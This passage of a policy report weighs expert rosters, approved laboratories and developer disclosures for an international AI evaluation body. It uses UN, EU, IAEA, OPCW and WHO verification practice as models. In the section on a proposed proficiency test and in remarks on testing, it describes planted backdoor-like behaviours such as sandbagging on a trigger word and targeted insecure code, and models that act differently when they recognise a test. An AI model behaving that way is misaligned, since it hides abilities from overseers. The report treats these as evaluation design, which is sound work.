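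Training so far consists of a basic course, after which experts can take shorter courses in particular skills, such as decontamination or managing a biological crime scene. The basic course, which UNODA standardized in 2022, covers the rules of an investigation, sampling, interviewing and the chain of custody that lets a sample serve as evidence. The two-week course in Johannesburg in July 2026 took 16 experts from 11 countries. An earlier course there ended with a two-day field exercise that included role players, mock newspaper articles and live television reporting.

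The only compulsory course is in field safety, and experts must complete it before they deploy. UNODA had run it six times by May 2026. Three of the sessions trained 20, 12 and 11 experts. If the other three trained no more than 20 each, at most 103 people have completed the course through the mechanism, or 16% of the qualified experts. A few others may have taken it in another UN job. The UN could still fill a team from this group, but it would have far fewer experts to choose from than the roster lists.

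UNODA held its first refresher course in October 2025, for experts who had taken basic training more than five years earlier, according to the January issue of UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Certificates for shipping infectious material expire after two years, so experts who earned one in September 2024 needed a new one by the autumn of 2026. UNODA scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for the week beginning 30 November 2026.

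This work depends on voluntary contributions, which came mainly from Canada and Britain in the past year. In January 2026 UNODA warned that less predictable funding might reduce its activities. Britain gave a further $847,500 in March, and UNODA ran three courses between May and July, moving one online to save money.

In its best-known investigation, in Syria in 2013, the UN drew most of its team from OPCW and WHO staff, who already worked together and had recent training. The roster has since grown and its training has improved, but the choice suggests that in a crisis an organization will prefer people who do the job every day.

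Five years between courses would be far too long in AI, because an expert who last tested a model in 2021 would hardly recognize the work now. But practice costs less, since it doesn't require a field site or role players. An AI body could ask each tester on its roster to run a short evaluation of a public model every three or four months, compare the results, and stop calling on those who no longer take part.

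### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission has set up a roster specifically for general-purpose AI models, a scientific panel of 60 members, the most the rules allow, who serve two-year renewable terms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own full powers began a year later. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 but appointed the members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel existed for only the last two months of the year it was meant to cover.

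The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, offensive hacking and the measurement of computing power. The Commission also asked them to declare five years of jobs, consultancies and research funding, as well as current investments. They could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, either when they applied or during their term.

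The rules add national quotas. The panel should have one to three experts from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and at least four-fifths of its members must come from these countries. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed for the quotas. Zenner doubted that small countries such as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert, and wanted members in their 20s and 30s who work on frontier AI.

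According to the European Commission's list, 49 members come from the quota countries, one more than the minimum, and every EU state has at least one. People with practical experience still got in under the quotas. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation organization Apollo Research, counts towards the German seats, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR, counts towards the Swedish seats. Bengio and Brundage are among the 11 members from elsewhere. Most of the 60 are academics, though, and the list does not show how many could run an evaluation themselves.

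The Commission sets no number of working days. Members should attend meetings regularly, prepare for them, comment on drafts and put in whatever effort their tasks need, and they may not delegate the work. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads it, and two contributors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides for paying these three if the AI Office asked for the work. Other members can only claim expenses. Members may start work on an alert themselves, but the rules guarantee no fee for it, so busy experts have a financial reason to wait for instructions rather than look for danger on their own.

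The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". It can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). At least 31 of the 60 members must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding documents or testing the model, and it can close the alert without doing either. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can pause that period by asking for more information.

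To see a company's documents, the rapporteur needs the support of 20 members and then the AI Office's approval. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, so the other members could have to vote on an alert without seeing the strongest evidence for it. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes a majority harder to get when the evidence of danger exists only inside the company.

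The panel as a body can help design tests of models but cannot run them. The rules give it no laboratory, computing power or direct access to a developer's systems. It met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, and the AI Office would have been responsible for any new tests of those models.

Individual panel members can do such testing, because the Commission may appoint them as outside experts under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it appoint them directly. Testers could get access to model weights and anything else the developer's employees can use, and the Commission can require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. This is much more access than METR's API access to Opus 5.5, and it alone might persuade some good evaluators to take the work.

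The appointment has a separate conflict check covering contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the choice of expert. The Commission can also set up a standing list of evaluators from outside the panel and pick from it without a new competition. If it does, the EU's arrangement will resemble the UN's, with one roster mainly for advice and another for testing.

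### How 200 names become six

Suppose an organization has 200 people on its roster and needs specialists in hacking tests next month. If 30% are free, half of those have no conflict of interest and a fifth have the right specialty, then it can expect

200 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6 people.

Six people working for two weeks provide 12 person-weeks, slightly less than the earlier estimate for testing one risk with existing tests. Six is also only an average, and with these chances, about one call in seven would produce three people or fewer.

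The multiplication assumes that the three conditions are independent, which is probably too optimistic. People who know how to test AI agents are in demand, so they are less likely than the average roster member to be free and more likely to have worked for a developer.

| Assumptions | People available |
|---|---|
| 200 names, 30% free, 50% without a conflict, 20% with the right specialty | 6 |
| Only 15% of the specialists are free | 3 |
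| Only 15% of the specialists are free, and 25% of those have no conflict | 1.5 |
| 60 names already screened for conflicts, 30% free, 20% with the right specialty | 3.6 |

The roster in the last row is about as large as the EU's panel. A roster that size would give the Commission just enough people for a rapporteur and two contributors on one specialized task. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, so two urgent requests in the same field could occupy every suitable expert.

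Increasing the share of experts who are free would help more than adding names. On the first row's assumptions, doubling that share would raise the expected number of people from six to 12 with the existing list. To expect ten people without changing the share, the organization would need about 333 names, and it would have to vet and train them all. The organization could pay employers a retainer to release particular people for, say, four weeks a year, on dates agreed in advance. Developers' launch dates would still change, so some of those weeks would go to building tests instead.

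Even a good roster could not replace permanent evaluators. The earlier base case needed 960 person-weeks a year. If each expert worked four weeks a year, that would take 240 suitable, available experts, more than two and a half times AISI's technical staff of about 90. A roster is better for rare specialties and for second opinions on a worrying result.

### A small pool with close ties to the developers

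The assumption that half of a roster has no conflict of interest may be generous. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that there are few qualified evaluators and that they overlap heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter most. An evaluator with no financial tie to a company might still look for the same dangers as the company's staff and miss the same ones.

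The makeup of the EU's panel gives this argument some support. Five of its 60 members are current or former members of one Cambridge research centre, according to the University of Cambridge, and ten belong to one European research network, according to ELLIS (2026). Brundage used to work at OpenAI. But most people in any new field trained at a few places, and people who trained together often disagree. Former company staff are also among the people who best know how to draw out a model's full ability, so excluding them could weaken a roster's tests even though it would make the roster look more independent.

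People disagree about how strictly to limit experts' ties to industry. Zenner would accept experts with such ties as long as enough others had none and the group as a whole was impartial. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties takes a harder line in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, warning that AI providers could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial. Zenner's rule seems workable when a roster is used for advice, because many people contribute to one opinion. It is much less safe for testing, where two or three people may produce the whole result.

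Kalkar and colleagues want to enlarge the pool through training and a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew periodically. They mention an existing privacy credential that lasts two years. That would be too long for frontier testing, because time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between renewals if they keep doubling every 3.6 months. Kalkar and colleagues also say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, though the European Commission has begun to consult experts on qualifications for the outside evaluators whom developers use.

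They also propose proficiency tests for individuals, in which evaluators analyse a case whose answer the organizer already knows, much as the OPCW tests its laboratories. Where possible, the organizer would mix these cases into ordinary work so that evaluators didn't know which ones were tests. This would show much more about their skill than an exam on terminology. In 2025 Anthropic tried something similar when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not, so a fair test of skill would need to give everyone the same access.

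A certificate would not fix a bad evaluation method. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, an evaluator can apply a method correctly even though the method cannot support the conclusion. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the profession's growth. But proficiency tests would be useful even to a body that never adopted the certificate, because it could use them to admit a talented 25-year-old without a PhD and remove a well-known expert who could no longer do the work.

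American states have started to create demand for outside evaluators. Laws passed in 2026 set up voluntary recognition of independent evaluators in California and a pilot scheme in Connecticut, while Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Steady work should eventually draw more people into the field, but training takes time, and in the first years audit firms would compete with an international roster for many of the same evaluators.

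## In-house laboratories and networks of approved laboratories

Visiting experts leave with most of what they know, but a laboratory keeps the methods, equipment and records that let someone else repeat a test months later and check the first result. An international body that called a company's model dangerous would need this, because the company would dispute the finding. The body could build its own laboratory, approve outside ones, or do both, as the IAEA and the OPCW do.

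### What an AI laboratory would contain and cost

An AI laboratory would consist mostly of software and files, rather than the instruments that fill a chemical laboratory. It would need code that runs tests and stores the logs, tasks that no developer has seen, records of how people performed on those tasks, and results from earlier models. It would also need secure rooms and some computing power, mainly to run downloadable models and the AI systems that mark answers. Closed models would add little to that computing need, because developers usually run them on their own computers and let evaluators connect to them.

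Governments tend to publish budgets for whole institutes, so the cost of the laboratory alone must be estimated from other figures. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips, or about £41,000 per chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost £2.6 million, although a small cluster would probably cost more per chip. Running tests adds to the cost because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, institutes testing hacking skills in 2025 allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used them all would cost $25.

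| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 chips | Isambard-AI's cost per chip | £2.6 million, once |
| Test runs for 24 releases | 1,000 runs each, 2.5 million tokens per run | $0.6 million a year |
| Test runs with much longer tasks | 25 million tokens per run | $6 million a year |
| Human comparison times | 100 tasks of 40 hours, three attempts each at $100 an hour, replaced every seven months | $2.1 million a year |
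| Pay for 36 evaluators | New P-4 staff in Vienna | $4.8 million a year |

The prices of tokens and labour are guesses, and the table leaves out secure rooms, support staff and the work of writing the tasks. Still, an AI laboratory would probably be cheaper to set up than a nuclear or chemical one but unusually expensive to keep up to date, because at the current pace of AI progress a set of difficult tasks stays useful for months, compared with many years for a good mass spectrometer.

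### One sample's route through the IAEA's laboratories

The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, about 35 kilometres from Vienna. One measures samples of uranium and plutonium that inspectors take from nuclear plants to check the operators' accounts. Another handles environmental samples, which are cotton cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces to pick up dust. The IAEA finished modernizing these laboratories in 2015, at a cost of about €80 million. More than 20 outside laboratories, known as the Network of Analytical Laboratories, share the work.

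Staff at Seibersdorf pack the cloths into sealed kits in a clean room, so that no stray uranium gets onto them. At the plant, an inspector in fresh gloves wipes a cloth over a pipe or machinery, double-bags it, and wipes the same area with several more. Back at Seibersdorf, staff replace the name of the plant with a code and screen the cloths for radioactivity. They keep at least one in reserve and send others to different laboratories in the network, whose analysts don't know where the dust came from.

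The analysts look for uranium particles far thinner than a hair and measure the isotopes in them. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 50% came from enriched material. The laboratories send their results to the IAEA, where staff match the codes to places and compare the findings with what the state has declared. If two laboratories disagree, the IAEA can have the reserve cloth analysed.

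In 2003 laboratories analyzing cloths from Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. Two years later the IAEA compared the particles with samples from parts that Pakistan had supplied, and the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The laboratories could establish what the particles were but not how they had got there, and the IAEA could later settle most of that question only because it had kept good records of what the laboratories found.

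An AI body would find it easier to give two laboratories identical samples, because every copy of a model file is the same. Hiding where a model came from is much harder, because its style often identifies it and its answers may include its name. The developer of a closed model also knows who is testing it, unless the institutes all connect through the international body's own account. The body would depend on the developer to keep a reserve sample, since companies alter and withdraw models. An access agreement should therefore oblige the developer to keep a frozen copy available for repeat tests, perhaps for two years.

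### How the OPCW approves laboratories

The OPCW relies more on outside laboratories. Its own laboratory, in a centre near The Hague that opened in 2023 and cost about €34 million, prepares inspectors' instruments and organizes tests of other laboratories' skill. Real samples that need off-site analysis go to laboratories that the OPCW has approved, or "designated".

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the criteria for designation. A laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and its last three results must be three A's, or two A's and a B. Once designated, it must normally take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw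 its designation, and in either case sends it no more real samples until it regains full designation.

In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of which were suspended. The suspended laboratories are presumably the only four on the list that fell short of the required grades, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Japan's laboratory got C, C and B in its last three tests and would need two A's in a row to qualify again. By contrast, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down has kept its designation for 25 years, according to Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025).

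The OPCW's list includes laboratories in China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, many of them belonging to armed forces or defence ministries. These governments would not trust one another's claims about a chemical attack, but their laboratories all take the same tests. No African laboratory is on the list, an obvious weakness that the OPCW tries to correct by pairing less experienced laboratories with stronger ones for training.

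### What happens in a proficiency test

The 58th test, the most recent with available results, ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish laboratory helped evaluate the results. Neither could take the test itself, and each received an A for its work. Participants have 15 days to find the chemicals and report them with supporting data. They then discuss a preliminary evaluation with OPCW staff and have two weeks to comment on it.

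Of the 25 laboratories that took the test for a grade, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D, according to OPCW (2026). Twenty-two of the 25 reported all seven chemicals, but ten of those lost marks because their data did not prove what they had found. Hungary's military laboratory named all seven correctly but received a D because the evaluators rejected its evidence for every one. A laboratory that makes any error must explain the cause and its remedy in writing before it can enter the next test.

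In *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*, Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) describe taking an earlier test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two designated American laboratories. Organizers often add substances such as diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to find. Livermore's software compared an unknown substance with a library of known ones and gave an 85% probability that it was a particular sulphur compound. The chemists made that compound, ran it through the same instrument and found that it didn't match. They then made a second compound with the same atoms in a different arrangement, a breakdown product of mustard gas, and it matched. The library entry was wrong, and a team that relied on it would have failed the test.

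Koester and colleagues write that a laboratory that reports a wrong chemical loses its designation, although the OPCW's rules also allow a temporary suspension. Either penalty is reasonable because a false report could lead one government to accuse another of using chemical weapons.

### Why a real sample goes to two laboratories

A laboratory with three A's can still make a mistake, so the OPCW does not rely on one result. Inspectors divide a real sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five are available for analysis elsewhere. If off-site analysis is necessary, at least two outside laboratories receive portions, according to the OPCW. LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* adds that they may also receive a control sample and a blank in unmarked containers, so that the analysts don't know which of the three is real.

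Matching results from separate laboratories make a finding much harder to dismiss. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes how a Dutch and a German laboratory examined tissue from one victim using several methods, and the agreement between their results gave the evidence a high grade. The two laboratories had to earn trust mainly through their analysis, because the OPCW had no official proficiency test for such biomedical samples until 2016.

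The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories worked on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This makes it harder for a government to pressure the analysts.

Doing every AI evaluation twice would double the base case of 960 person-weeks a year. A body could instead repeat only the evaluations whose findings someone might act on. Six repeat evaluations, each covering a single risk and taking 13 person-weeks, would add 78 person-weeks, or about 8%. The second institute should use its own tests and software where possible, because a flaw in a shared program would produce the same error in both sets of results.

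### Three joint tests of AI models

The Network of national institutes is the closest thing AI has to a network of approved laboratories. Its members carried out three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to compare methods.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members taking part | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | The same nine as in February |
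| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests of five kinds | Tasks for AI agents, which use tools |
| Who ran the main tests | The three institutes, separately except for the language test | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks; the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia for hacking |

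The first exercise reveals the most about the institutes themselves, because three teams separately gave the same model the same questions. On school mathematics, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, about 95% in the British test and about 96% in the American test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

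The gap was wider on a reading test, with 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the British. The scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions, not because anyone had made an error. If a regulator had set a limit of 80, the model's legal status would have depended on which institute tested it. The test used public questions that models already answered well, and evaluators have far more choices to make when they test for dangerous abilities.

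In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu, a language of southern India. The AI judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

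Translation caused problems that no software would have caught. In one prompt, copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* counted as a breach of copyright, but Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. An international body needs people who can spot such problems, which is one of the better arguments for spreading laboratories across many countries instead of relying on two or three excellent ones.

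The third exercise tested agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. On fraud and data leaks, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. But each language had only 156 tasks, each agent ran them once, and many failures had nothing to do with safety. Sometimes a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent was supposed to use. Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. People did not always agree with one another either.

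For the hacking tests, three members tried two models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other did so for 49%, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and hardly at all after that, so a small institute could halve the cost by stopping at five. Faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the success rates may have been too low.

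The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse as the evaluators increased the randomness of its output, while Model F stayed about the same. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, and a chemist who swapped two sample labels in a proficiency test would fail it. The summary is probably wrong, since the full report explains which settings kept Model F steady.

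These exercises gave the institutes practice in working together, and Australia used its part in the third to involve five outside research groups and companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercises did not show which institutes are good at finding dangerous properties, because nobody knew the right answers in advance and Singapore ran most of the second exercise and half of the third on everyone's behalf.

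### What the Network's members have agreed on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are hard to object to. Evaluators should know why they are running a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, state how uncertain the results are and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

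More specific guidance followed in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on about 70–80% of their test questions and keep the other 20–30% unseen for the final score. It recommends keeping some questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It also warns that the same model may perform worse on one company's servers than on another's, and suggests checking a few results against published scores before starting a full run.

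This would be a good manual for a new laboratory, but it covers only automatically scored tests, mainly ones that somebody else has already written. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by subject experts, trials with human participants, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Members plan to turn to agents next, but the methods agreed so far cover the work that institutes had the least to disagree about.

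Members could not agree on five questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how rigid a report template should be, and how to test a complete AI product instead of the model inside it. Individual institutes have since offered their own answers. According to AISI's summary, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, favours openness except about dangerous data and methods of getting round safeguards. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole products because those are what people use.

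The disagreement about report templates would matter a great deal to a network of approved laboratories. The OPCW can grade Hungary's report against Sweden's because both have to meet the same standard of evidence. If each AI institute decides for itself what a report should contain, nobody can grade the reports fairly.

Politics may limit the Network more than methodology does. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that American participation is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", so the Network is unlikely to admit a Chinese institute.

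### A proficiency test for AI institutes

An AI proficiency test could follow the chemical one quite closely. The organizer would take a downloadable model and train it to have, say, seven hidden properties. For example, the model might decode an invented cipher, do badly at chemistry unless the prompt contains a certain word, or write less secure code for users from one country. The properties should be harmless in themselves, because it would be reckless to train a dangerous model and send it to a dozen institutes. The organizer would also add decoys, such as an odd writing style, that might look suspicious to a careless evaluator.

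Each institute would receive three unmarked models: the altered one, the original, and a control that had been trained a similar amount without acquiring any of the seven properties. Without the control, an institute could guess which model had been altered by comparing files. All institutes would get the same access, the same computing budget and 15 days. Their reports would have to include logs and instructions detailed enough for an outsider to repeat each finding.

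The organizer would then calculate two results:

Detection rate = planted properties reported with sufficient evidence ÷ properties planted

False alarms = reported properties that nobody else can reproduce

Detection rates and false alarm rates should stay separate, because an institute could get a perfect detection rate by reporting everything it could think of, or avoid false alarms entirely by reporting nothing. The definition of a false alarm also has to allow for surprises. A chemist usually knows what went into a sample, but training can change a model in ways that its trainer did not intend. If a second institute reproduces an unexpected finding, the organizer has learned something and should not deduct marks.

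A single test would be a poor measure of an institute's ability. An institute with a 90% chance of finding each of seven properties has only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of finding them all. The OPCW's rule of three A's, or two A's and a B, separates good laboratories from mediocre ones much better than a single test does. The figures below assume that all properties are equally hard to find, that each discovery is independent, and that there are no false alarms.

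| Chance of finding each property | Chance of an A in one test | Chance of qualifying over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 6% |
| 90% | 48% | 36% |
| 95% | 70% | 72% |
| 99% | 93% | 98% |

A rule this strict might leave an AI body with very few approved institutes at first. It could begin with trial rounds that don't count, as the OPCW does for newcomers, and lower the required grades if necessary. Two tests a year would take only roughly 7% of the evaluation time of an institute with 12 evaluators, since five people working for 15 days use about 11 person-weeks. Preparing the models would take the organizer considerably more work, and it could never use the same ones twice.

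Passing the test would prove that an institute can find certain hidden properties within a deadline and document them properly. Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective showed that such a test can tell teams apart. Passing would not prove that the institute could find a similar ability that arose through ordinary training. Planted properties could be easier to detect, because deliberate training may leave traces that ordinary training does not, or harder, if the organizer hid them well. The test would also have to measure some ordinary skills, with every institute trying to draw the best performance out of the same unaltered model.

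### No reference standard for danger

Evaluating AI differs from chemistry here because institutes have no reference sample to compare a model with. Livermore's chemists could settle an argument by making the suspected substance and running it through their instrument. Thiodiglycol, one of the seven chemicals in the latest test, is the same substance in California and in Sweden. To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, institutes can only choose tasks that they think require this ability, and they may choose badly.

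A shared reference model would help with part of the problem. The Network could pick a downloadable model, freeze it, and ask each institute to test it alongside every new one. If an institute's score for the reference model was clearly below the others', as Singapore's first mathematics score was, the institute would know to check its software before publishing. The results would be comparable, but they could still be wrong because all the institutes might be using tasks that fail to detect the danger.

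Trials with human participants come closer to a true standard for checking other tests. If novices with a model's help complete a harmless laboratory procedure much more often than novices without it, the tests that predicted this deserve more trust. But such trials are slow, and the models tested may be out of date by the time anyone has analysed the results.

The whole scheme would be difficult to run at the speed AI requires. The OPCW has been working towards an official test for biological toxins since 2016. It has organized seven exercises and two trial tests, the second of which covered ricin and ended in March 2026, but the test is still not official (OPCW, 2026). Because AI systems change much faster than toxins do, AI institutes would have to develop each test in a few months and accept that it will be rougher.

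Governments, not laboratories, would also have to decide what counts as dangerous. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals and families of chemicals that its members agreed to control, so a confirmed result has legal meaning. Even if two AI institutes with perfect records agreed that a model could complete 70% of a set of hacking tasks, their governments could still disagree about whether to let the company release it.

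## Relying on what developers disclose

Even a good network of laboratories could find out only part of what governments want to know. The developer is the first to learn how it trained a model, which of its staff use the model and what went wrong, and outsiders may never find out. An international body would therefore depend on developers for much of its information, whatever other methods it used. Checking that information takes fewer people than testing every model, but those people must be good at spotting weak evidence and omissions.

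### Why inspections start with a declaration

Nuclear inspections begin with a state's list of its nuclear material and facilities, which the IAEA compares with what its inspectors measure. Krawec describes a third source of information, which includes news reports, scientific papers and what other states volunteer. IAEA staff check the three against one another about once a year for each state.

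A declaration is useful even from a party that may be cheating, because a false declaration is evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples indicated several operations in different years. Inspectors couldn't tell how much plutonium was missing, but they could show that the declaration was wrong. Without a declaration, they would have had to search for a secret stock with little idea of where to start.

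Assessing a developer's report takes much the same skills as writing one. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Some of the evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

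A machine learning engineer with no training in surveys could easily have missed those problems. A body that reviewed such reports would also need a statistician, a security engineer to judge claims about preventing theft, and a specialist for each major risk. A lawyer and an evaluator would have to work together to write follow-up questions that a company can't answer evasively. Then a few people would have to visit the company, inspect its logs and repeat some of its tests.

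Comparing the reports with public information takes less staff time. An IAEA database collects relevant articles, papers and social media posts twice a day. According to Krawec, each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on the entries. Krawec considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because it needs no company's permission. Six analysts at an AI body, each spending an hour a day on one company, would together do less than one full-time job. They could look for research papers, chip shipments or job advertisements that don't fit what a company has reported.

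### What each access level can establish

How much access evaluators need depends on the claim they are checking. They can use a released chatbot to check whether it refuses dangerous requests, but they need company records to check whether the company monitors all the AI agents it runs internally.

| Access level | What evaluators can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the evidence presented supports the conclusion | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
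| Public use of the model | What the released product does and refuses to do | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Special test access, with safeguards off and raw reasoning visible | Something closer to the model's full ability, and how well each safeguard works | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
| Model internals and training data | Some signs of hidden aims, and what further training brings out | How the company uses the model and responds to warnings |
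| Company records and interviews with staff | Whether the company followed its own rules | Events that nobody recorded or mentioned |
| Continuing access like an employee's | How models change during development, including those the company never releases | Whatever the company withholds from the evaluators |

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. An evaluator might read a company's safety records without seeing the model's internals. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, but might not be allowed to copy any data. An agreement should therefore list exactly what evaluators may see and use, because "full access" could mean many different things.

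Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the one behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the break-in did happen during an internal evaluation.

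Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor must rely on the company's own statements. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. The second requires more non-public information and covers the whole company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, so an international body should not promise governments that a developer has hidden nothing.

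More access doesn't always produce a clear answer. After its work inside Anthropic in the autumn, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic would not let it publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Evaluators who can't weigh ambiguous evidence would gain little from this kind of access.

### How WHO checks medicines

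WHO has relied on manufacturers' own data for decades, under a scheme called prequalification. It began with vaccines in 1987 and added medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in 2001. UN agencies and many poorer countries needed to buy cheap copies of these medicines but could not easily judge whether they worked. Manufacturers apply to reach a large market, since UNICEF and other big buyers look for approval from WHO or a trusted national regulator.

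The manufacturer submits a dossier in a standard format. It covers the ingredients, the production process, how long the medicine keeps, and usually a study showing that the copy reaches the bloodstream as the original does. WHO's staff check that the dossier is complete, and then assessors, many of them from national regulators, review it. Typically around 20 assessors meet in Copenhagen for about a week, about every two months. The assessors send questions to the manufacturer, and the exchange may go through several rounds.

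On those figures, the visiting assessors supply about 120 person-weeks a year, less than three full-time employees would. They are worth more than that total suggests, because WHO gets a specialist in each part of the dossier without employing one all year. WHO's permanent staff prepare the files, chase replies and keep the standards consistent from one session to the next. The assessors also go home knowing more about how other countries judge evidence.

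Inspectors then visit the factory and sometimes the laboratory that ran the study. Two or three inspectors usually spend three to five days at a site, and at least one often comes from a national inspectorate. WHO aims to complete a full assessment in about 270 days, excluding the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions, so an application can take well over a year. Since 2013 manufacturers have paid fees to WHO, not to the individual assessors, and these are now tens of thousands of dollars for a new medicine. Donors have covered much of the remaining cost.

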